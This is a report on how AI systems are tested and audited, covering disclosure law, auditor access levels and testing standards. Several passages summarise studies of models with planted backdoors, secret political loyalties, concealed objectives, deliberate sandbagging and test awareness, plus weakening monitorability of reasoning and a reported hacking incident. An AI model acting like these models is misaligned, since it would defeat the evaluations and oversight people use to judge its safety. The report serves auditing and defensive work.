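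*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposes two remedies for this. One is a standard flaw report, which would record details such as the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and the people it might affect. The other is a disclosure coordination centre, which would pass each report on to every developer concerned. FLARE-AI, the reporting system described earlier, does part of the centre's job. It can't make developers respond, and they may still decide that the reported behaviour is not a flaw.

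### Europe's 24-hour clock

Until 2026, disclosing vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary for companies, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready*. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the duty covers products already on the market, and another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues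 after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

These duties cover some AI behaviour. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. According to its introductory text, makers of high-risk AI systems should consider adversarial attacks and other attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves. CMS, another law firm, considers a business the manufacturer if it sells a product containing an AI model under its own name, even if another company built the model.

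But the reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The act's introduction describes this as a security breach affecting users or other people. If hidden instructions made an AI assistant in the shop's till software send customer data to a thief, the software's maker would probably have to report it. Biased advice would not qualify if no attacker was involved. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has misused it but hasn't necessarily breached anybody's security.

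The duty also covers only products, not how a company deploys an agent (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). The act would probably not cover the shop's chatbot as part of a website, but might cover it as part of a shopping app that customers download.

Most findings from authorised tests do not trigger the duty. The act's introduction exempts vulnerabilities that people discover through good-faith testing, though anyone can report them voluntarily. The duty can apply if a test uncovers signs of an earlier attack, because the maker then has reason to believe that someone has already exploited the flaw.

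The European Commission's final guidance of July 2026 on the Cyber Resilience Act is not binding. An earlier draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), left the overlap with the EU's AI Act to possible later guidance. It also noted that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Cyber Resilience Act authoritatively. Borderline cases such as jailbreaks may therefore remain unsettled for years.

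### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

A disclosure deadline works best when a fix is likely to arrive in time. If no fix is possible, publishing when a 90-day deadline expires gives attackers a method that still works, but waiting for a fix could mean never publishing.

The case for withholding details is that AI attacks are unusually easy to copy. Many are written in ordinary sentences and need no programming, and OWASP warns that AI agents can automatically turn a published description into a working attack. OWASP's scoring system therefore treats a published demonstration as almost as serious as an attack in progress. The harm from publishing details can also last longer than it does with software, because users can't protect themselves by installing an update.

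Zou and colleagues published their method and code after informing the companies concerned. They argued that the techniques were straightforward and that any determined team would eventually discover them. The independent rediscovery of Carlini and colleagues' attack partly supports this. Secrecy also hurts the people who build on a model. The shop can't sensibly decide whether to let its chatbot issue refunds without knowing how easily a stranger can control it. Developers who expect flaws to stay secret also have less reason to spend money on defences.

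The two sides disagree less if the description of a flaw is kept separate from the text that exploits it. The shop needs to know the class of attack, the conditions under which it works, its success rate and which permissions to restrict, and a finder can publish this without a working example. Other developers need the example to test their own models, but a coordination centre could send it to them privately.

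Under this compromise, outside researchers can't check a claim because they don't have the attack itself, and a private mailing list will miss many of the people who run open models. The compromise also makes sense only while the attack is still private, because once criminals are using it, withholding the text mainly keeps it from defenders.

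## What outside access misses and what deeper access adds

A tester who can only query a model may miss flaws that someone with its weights or training data would find. Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is, and therefore about how much access outside auditors need.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Since testers can't try every input, they have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss rare failures such as backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

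Black-box testers also can't study a system's parts separately. If the shoe shop's chatbot declines to reveal an order, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter caught its reply. Their results can be misleading too. A model that screens job applicants may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination but still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to those cases alone. Asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match its reasoning.

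Queries also reveal little about the cause of a failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have tampered with its training data, a document it retrieves or a web page it reads. The firm can check its logs and documents, and the model's provider can check the training data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's replies has to infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

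Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. They add a level called de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any process on the model through the developer's systems but can't copy its weights.

| Access | What auditors can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for attacks by trial and error, and reuse attacks built on another model |
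| Grey-box | All of the above, and use output probabilities to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | All of the above, and build attacks from gradients, alter activations, study internal mechanisms and train the model further |
| White-box | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, methods and source code, and design tests to complement the developer's own |

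Testers with access to a model's gradients can find stronger attacks with less computation. Many black-box attacks, including those built on a stand-in model, only approximate what an attacker with the gradients can calculate directly. White-box methods also find attacks that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to think of. Testers who can train the model further can check whether a harmful ability is still present after safety training, since a few examples are sometimes enough to bring it back. Access to training data can also reveal problems, as when researchers examined widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

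The argument's most ambitious claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect examples of its behavior. If an auditor with white-box access found that the model's internal activations did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models. This benefit is therefore less certain than the advantage in finding attacks.

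### The case for queries as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained structure and the finished model. Only the finished model shows how the system will behave, because the same data or procedure can produce very different models.

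The other kinds of access can still be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed began weighting emotional reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weighting might have questioned it earlier, but could not have worked out its exact effects without access to the finished system.

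Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. It exposes few trade secrets, lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred, and allows them to keep using the same test when the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur argue that AI is particularly well suited to such tests because it is easy to query repeatedly. Managers who know an auditor is watching can hide their prejudices, whereas the results of black-box tests on AI are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

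The two positions are compatible on the main point, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. They also agree with Casper and colleagues that deeper access can reveal more about how to fix a problem. The two sides disagree mostly about what level of access should be normal. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything, partly because an audit tailored to each system would be hard to repeat widely. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the accepted standard and lead the public to trust systems that nobody has examined properly.

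Cen and Alur also suggest deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules, its owner has little reason to provide evidence that might show otherwise. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the owner has to provide enough evidence to prove that it does. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with "statistically significant" results, but doesn't say which presumption applies.

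Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later measured the value of access directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

In one task, auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups on average. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors. This is unsurprising, because the gap between the groups is a property of the classifier's outputs.

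Access mattered much more when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Auditors with access to every layer averaged roughly 0.7.

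The researchers also had auditors look for lies told by four large language models. Auditors trained on 3,000 conversations scored 0.90 without access to the models' internal layers. Those trained on 100 conversations scored 0.92 if they could see the layer nearest the output, and access to more layers added little. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on.

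The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and a better-designed auditor might have done more with the same access. But the results suggest that setting one level of access for every audit makes little sense. They also show that an auditor with full access to a model can still look for the wrong kind of lie.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

There is a mathematical proof that black-box testing fails to detect one kind of flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank noticing.

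The contractor can do this with a digital signature, a string that proves who approved a message. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The contractor treats each loan application as a message *m* followed by some minor details *z*, and adds a signature check to the honest model *h*. The resulting model, *b*, works as follows:

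*b*(*m*, *z*) = the contractor's chosen answer, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*

*b*(*m*, *z*) = *h*(*m*, *z*), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the contractor replaces *z* with a signature of *m*. The two models give different answers only when *z* is a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. Finding the backdoor through queries is therefore at least as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Seeing some altered applications would not help the tester create new ones.

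The theorem assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The theorem also assumes that the tester has realistic computing time and can only query the model. The attacker must control the finished model, so the theorem applies to a dishonest contractor but not to a stranger who can only send messages to the shop's chatbot. The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has planted one in a commercial product.

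An auditor with white-box access might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't disguise it. But they also proved that white-box access isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data couldn't efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve.

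The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each application and averaging the model's answers. This stops small changes from having a large effect. The noise has to be larger than the contractor's changes, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. A contractor who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

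*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers have a harder task if they can plant a backdoor only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. The model must be able to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too by repeating the training.

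This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the loan contractor builds the backdoor into the model directly. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding them may be the hardest part. In practice, the bank is at greater risk from a contractor who controls all of training than from someone who can only slip examples into the data.

### Searching for planted secrets

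Researchers also study access by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only query the model did not. Because only one team was limited to queries, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

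In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged violence or sabotage about 70% of the time. Otherwise they almost always behaved like ordinary assistants.

The researchers tried five fixed techniques, including asking the models directly and writing the start of their replies for them. None exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician it served. Knowing what kind of user would trigger it was not enough. Auditors who knew the politician's name succeeded in at most 17% of attempts with any one technique. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, so zero successes in one set of attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but every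 technique had zero successes when the auditor didn't know the name.

Checking the training data worked better. Another language model rated random samples and picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with less precision when they were rare. This is a good argument for outside-the-box access, at least when the secret comes from visibly harmful training examples.

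*AuditBench*, by contrast, found that tools that read or altered a model's activations sometimes helped but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and submitted ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. One activation tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

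Auditors with white-box access can use the black-box tools too, so this does not mean that they are better off without it. The best black-box tools also required more access than a public chat window gives, because the shop's customers can't make its chatbot continue raw text or write the start of its reply. The agent used some tools badly. In two thirds of the investigations where it had the raw-text tool without the helper model, it never used the tool. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

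A model that deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, poses a different problem because it can hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one team built such models and another tried to detect them. The first team submitted five models, two of which were sandbagging. To make two of the other three models look suspicious, the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

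One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a smaller model's mistakes unless its instructions began with a secret password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and it stopped underperforming when the indentation of its tool descriptions changed.

The auditors first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. The probes had flagged Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, so the auditors gave them little weight. The auditors had more than black-box access at this stage, but access to the activations didn't help much in practice.

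The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught Cedar, but they classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises, and later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test tasks to measure what the models can really do. An outside tester can do this only with permission to train the model. The study had only one team of auditors, and its models were deliberately built to deceive them, so it can't show how often sandbagging would escape notice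 in practice. In a practice round with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked.

### When a model suspects a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it behaves better during tests, it can pass them without being safe in use. Ordinary software can do something similar. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy in emissions by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

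Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, but a language model can come to treat a situation as a possible test without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

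A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, so the figure does not show that 96% of the results were wrong. But at that rate, testers have few cases in which the model did not raise the possibility, and those are the ones they would most like to compare. The figure also undermines Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match real behaviour. That claim holds for a classifier that gives the same answer wherever a query comes from, but it is much less reliable for a model that can work out why someone is asking.

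Testers often learn about a model's suspicions from the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box testers only sometimes see this reasoning. The reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

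The road tests suggest one remedy: observing the system in ordinary use. The shop could compare its chatbot's behaviour in tests with its logs of real conversations, but an outside tester would need permission to see the logs. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, though they can't simply use real targets, as the incidents in which models attacked real companies show. With white-box access, they can look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations as well as in its written reasoning. The experience with Cedar suggests they would have trouble deciding how far to trust those signs.

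### Why developers limit access

Most outside evaluations still use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). One reason is the risk that someone could steal the weights, which would give a competitor the product itself and let criminals train away its safeguards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive. Deeper access also takes staff time, and auditors may have to work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues add that developers have a motive to limit access because an audit might expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits.

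Developers can address most of these concerns while still giving auditors access to more than the outputs. Under de facto white-box access, auditors send their analysis to the developer, which runs it on its own machines and returns the results. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. The developer would still need to check the results before returning them, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They consider the design of a secure but flexible interface an open research problem.

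Auditors can also work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", people who can see confidential information but have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are already common in financial auditing, would add legal penalties. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level developers already accept from employees, who may leave for a competitor.

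### From visitors to resident examiners

Until recently, outsiders got only limited access, even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

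Two developers have since given outsiders a more lasting role. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work within agreed limits. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

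These arrangements address much of what Casper and colleagues wanted, but only for a few chosen organisations. Goyal and colleagues describe the alternative as many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Embedded assessors depend on the developer's continued cooperation, which could make it harder for them to publish severe criticism. Developers could support both, since embedded assessors can check internal records while independent testers look for failures that nobody inside has thought of.

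METR's early work at Anthropic was still critical of the company. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It could not have learned this by querying the models.

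## Standards and frameworks for testing AI systems

A firm that tests the shoe shop's chatbot can draw on lists of risks, testing guides, formal standards and laws. The shop needs to know who issued each one, whether anyone has to follow it, what a tester has to do to follow it, and whether it specifies a level of access or a pass mark. Most of these documents specify neither, so the people who arrange the test decide both.

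### Lists of risks

Testers take much of their vocabulary from three public lists, none of which is binding. One is NIST AI 100-2, the classification of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues that supplied the five aims described earlier. It sorts attacks partly by how much the attacker knows, from black-box to white-box, but doesn't recommend how much knowledge a test should assume.

ATLAS, from the research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, and includes case studies such as the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, whose 2026 edition appeared on 3 August, ranks the ten risks that OWASP considers most important.

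These lists overlap with each other and with many other documents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 weaknesses from four lists to security controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. A software firm whose clients each ask about a different framework can use the crosswalk to see which controls the frameworks share.

The security company HiddenLayer explains that the OWASP Top 10, a list of risks, informs what to test, while a separate OWASP guide covers how to test it. According to Respan, an AI software company, the list's 2026 entry on prompt injection explains why language models are vulnerable to it. The shop's testers still have to decide where to put the hidden instructions, which action counts as success, how many attempts to make and who checks the results.

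Two firms could therefore both say they had tested a chatbot for all ten risks, even if one sent a single message for each risk and the other made thousands of attempts. The ranking is also for applications in general. Prompt injection is at the top, but a chatbot that reads only its customers' messages has little exposure to indirect injection. The lists are most useful for agreeing on names and finding gaps in a test plan.

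### Testing guides

OWASP has two longer documents that describe testing methods. Like OWASP's guide for websites, the AI Testing Guide numbers its tests individually. It groups them by whether they examine the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data. The security blog HackerNoobTips says the method is technology-agnostic and covers trustworthiness more broadly as well as security. An outsider with a chat window can run some of the tests, but examining the training data requires outside-the-box access.

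OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) came out on 20 October. It follows a shorter guide that OWASP announced in January 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The manual divides a test into eight phases, which correspond roughly to the four in NIST's 2008 guide. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes each phase as it stood in the July draft.

| NIST's phase | OWASP's phase | What testers do to an AI system |
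|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and scoping | Agree on objectives, skills and rules of engagement |
| Discovery | Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Work out the system's design and defences, for example by inferring the model family from how it refuses requests |
| Discovery | Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and match known threats to it |
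| Attack | Exploitation | Try attacks such as prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning and model extraction |
| Attack | Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts the chat session or leads to actions the system should not take |
| Attack | Post-exploitation and impact | Establish what data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is |
| Reporting | Evaluation and reporting | Score the results reproducibly and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff |
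| After the four phases | Post-engagement and remediation | Turn successful attacks into repeatable tests and rules for detecting them |

The steps follow much the same order as ordinary penetration testing, and most of the additions concern how AI systems behave. For example, if the shop's chatbot stores information about customers between sessions, the testers would start a new session to check whether the instructions they had planted still worked. The NIST guide also covers repairs, but as work done after the test.

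The manual's metrics include the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k (the success rate per test case after *k* attempts). The manual also covers poisoning of a model's training data, which can't be done through a chat window, so it isn't limited to black-box tests.

NeuralTrust has an interest in the manual's success because it sells AI security software and the appendix features one of its jailbreaking techniques. OWASP separately publishes criteria for judging companies that sell red teaming, according to its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. These criteria may be more useful than the manual to organizations that will never run their own tests.

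Other guides set out much the same sequence. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* starts with objectives and scope, then covers understanding the system, identifying threats, developing attack scenarios and running the tests. A guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) covers red teaming before and after release. The guides do not specify how much testing is enough.

### International standards

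The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The two bodies have published two documents relevant to AI security testing and are preparing two more on red teaming.

In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems (ISO, 2025). It gives "requirements and guidance" on applying the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI. Testers identify the risks in the system and in how people develop and maintain it, then choose techniques that suit those risks. The document is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. ETRI, the South Korean research institute that led the work, calls it a general standard that the parts on red teaming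 and generative AI will build on.

The red-teaming part, 42119-7, would offer "technology-agnostic guidance for conducting red teaming assessments on AI systems", according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025). Its planned contents include definitions, ways to identify attack routes, and procedures for planning, running and reporting a test. The entry lists it as a new project, registered on 15 April 2025. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), gives the same date and lists it as a work item, so testers cannot yet follow it.

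Singapore has proposed a further part, 42119-8, for generative AI systems that take text and return text. It would cover red teaming and benchmarking, in which testers score a system against a target set in advance. SmartCitiesWorld reports that delegates discussed the proposal at a meeting in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026 and that it is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

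The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes wider penetration testing. A firm could follow it fully without examining the software around the model or, for example, a shop's order database. The proposal also rules out specific figures, such as a minimum number of prompts.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. It was published on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), and applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard describes at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on what each one is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The advice is for defenders and can help testers choose what to look for, but it does not give them a procedure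 to follow.

### Europe's baseline standard

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) made testing a requirement in its December 2025 standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Woolslayer notes that the standard is not itself a legal requirement but expects it to influence audits and procurement.

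Its wording distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The main testing clauses are a mixture of the two.

| Clause | Who | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using" |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall ensure that everything they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process" |
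| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with the developers' support |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | "should use independent security testers" with relevant skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should share their findings with operators |
| 5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Should check that outputs don't let people reverse engineer the model or its training data, or gain "unintended influence" over the system |
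| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Should test a major update as they would a new model |

An operator is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, so the shop would have to test its chatbot even if the model's provider had already done so. But the provider is only advised to share its results, and the shop is only advised to hire independent testers, because both clauses use "should". Woolslayer also describes retesting after major updates as a requirement, although that clause uses "should" as well.

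The standard does not specify how much access testers need, and it sets no pass mark. A developer who ran tests for one afternoon and recorded the results could claim to meet clause 5.2.5-1, though an assessor might disagree. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

Another clause requires developers who offer a programming interface to protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how quickly anyone can send queries. This could make outside testing harder, because black-box testers often need to send thousands of queries and would have to arrange an exception. Developers must also tell operators about any threat that has no fix, and operators must tell users. This requirement supports the earlier argument for publishing an unfixable flaw without the text that exploits it.

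### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. A shop's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and able to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must address threats that include data poisoning, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but the article lets them choose the security tests. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which the provider also chooses.

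Article 55 applies to the makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The company behind the shop's model may have this duty, but the shop doesn't.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The dates for general-purpose models did not move. Tech Jacks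 Solutions (2026) reported in May that the political agreement kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the EU's AI Office.

Makers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is unusually specific about access. Signatories promise to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and other raw outputs "as appropriate", and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also commit to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. The promise not to retaliate is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

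Words such as "adequate" leave developers a lot of discretion, and the code does not guarantee this access to everyone who wants to test a model. It still goes beyond the ISO and ETSI documents by accounting for tests that need more than queries. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI show what such access can look like.

### China's pass marks

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is the only document here with numerical pass marks. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

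The standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. At least 90% of the model's output must be free of all of them, and an appendix gives reference methods for checking this.

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are free of the risks |
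| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. The model has to answer ordinary questions about sensitive topics such as China's political system, beliefs and history. Testers should update the question banks at least once a month. For the safe-content test, both people and automated tools check samples, and at least 90% of the samples must pass each check.

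These numbers give a clear pass or fail, but the test is less demanding than it may appear, because a model can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A model just below the limit can also pass by chance. If its true rate of safe answers is 89%, it has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions. At 88%, the chance is about 3%. A developer could also try again after a narrow failure.

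The test questions also differ from an attacker's. The standard calls for monitoring against malicious inputs, but it bases its pass marks on samples of prepared questions and does not require testers to adapt to the model's replies. A model could score 99% and still be compromised by a single jailbreak. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If these resemble the test questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

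Testers need more access than the shop's chat window provides. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so testers need to see replies before a filter can change or block them. For other parts of the assessment, assessors need outside-the-box access to sample the training data and read the company's records.

The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classifies the standard as recommended, which is what the "T" in GB/T means. But according to the standard's introduction, it supports the registration and evaluation of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register such a service has good reason to follow it. CSET's introduction to the translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

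### America's voluntary tests

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, as Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. They do not involve attacking the model itself, so a model that does badly at hacking may still be easy to manipulate.

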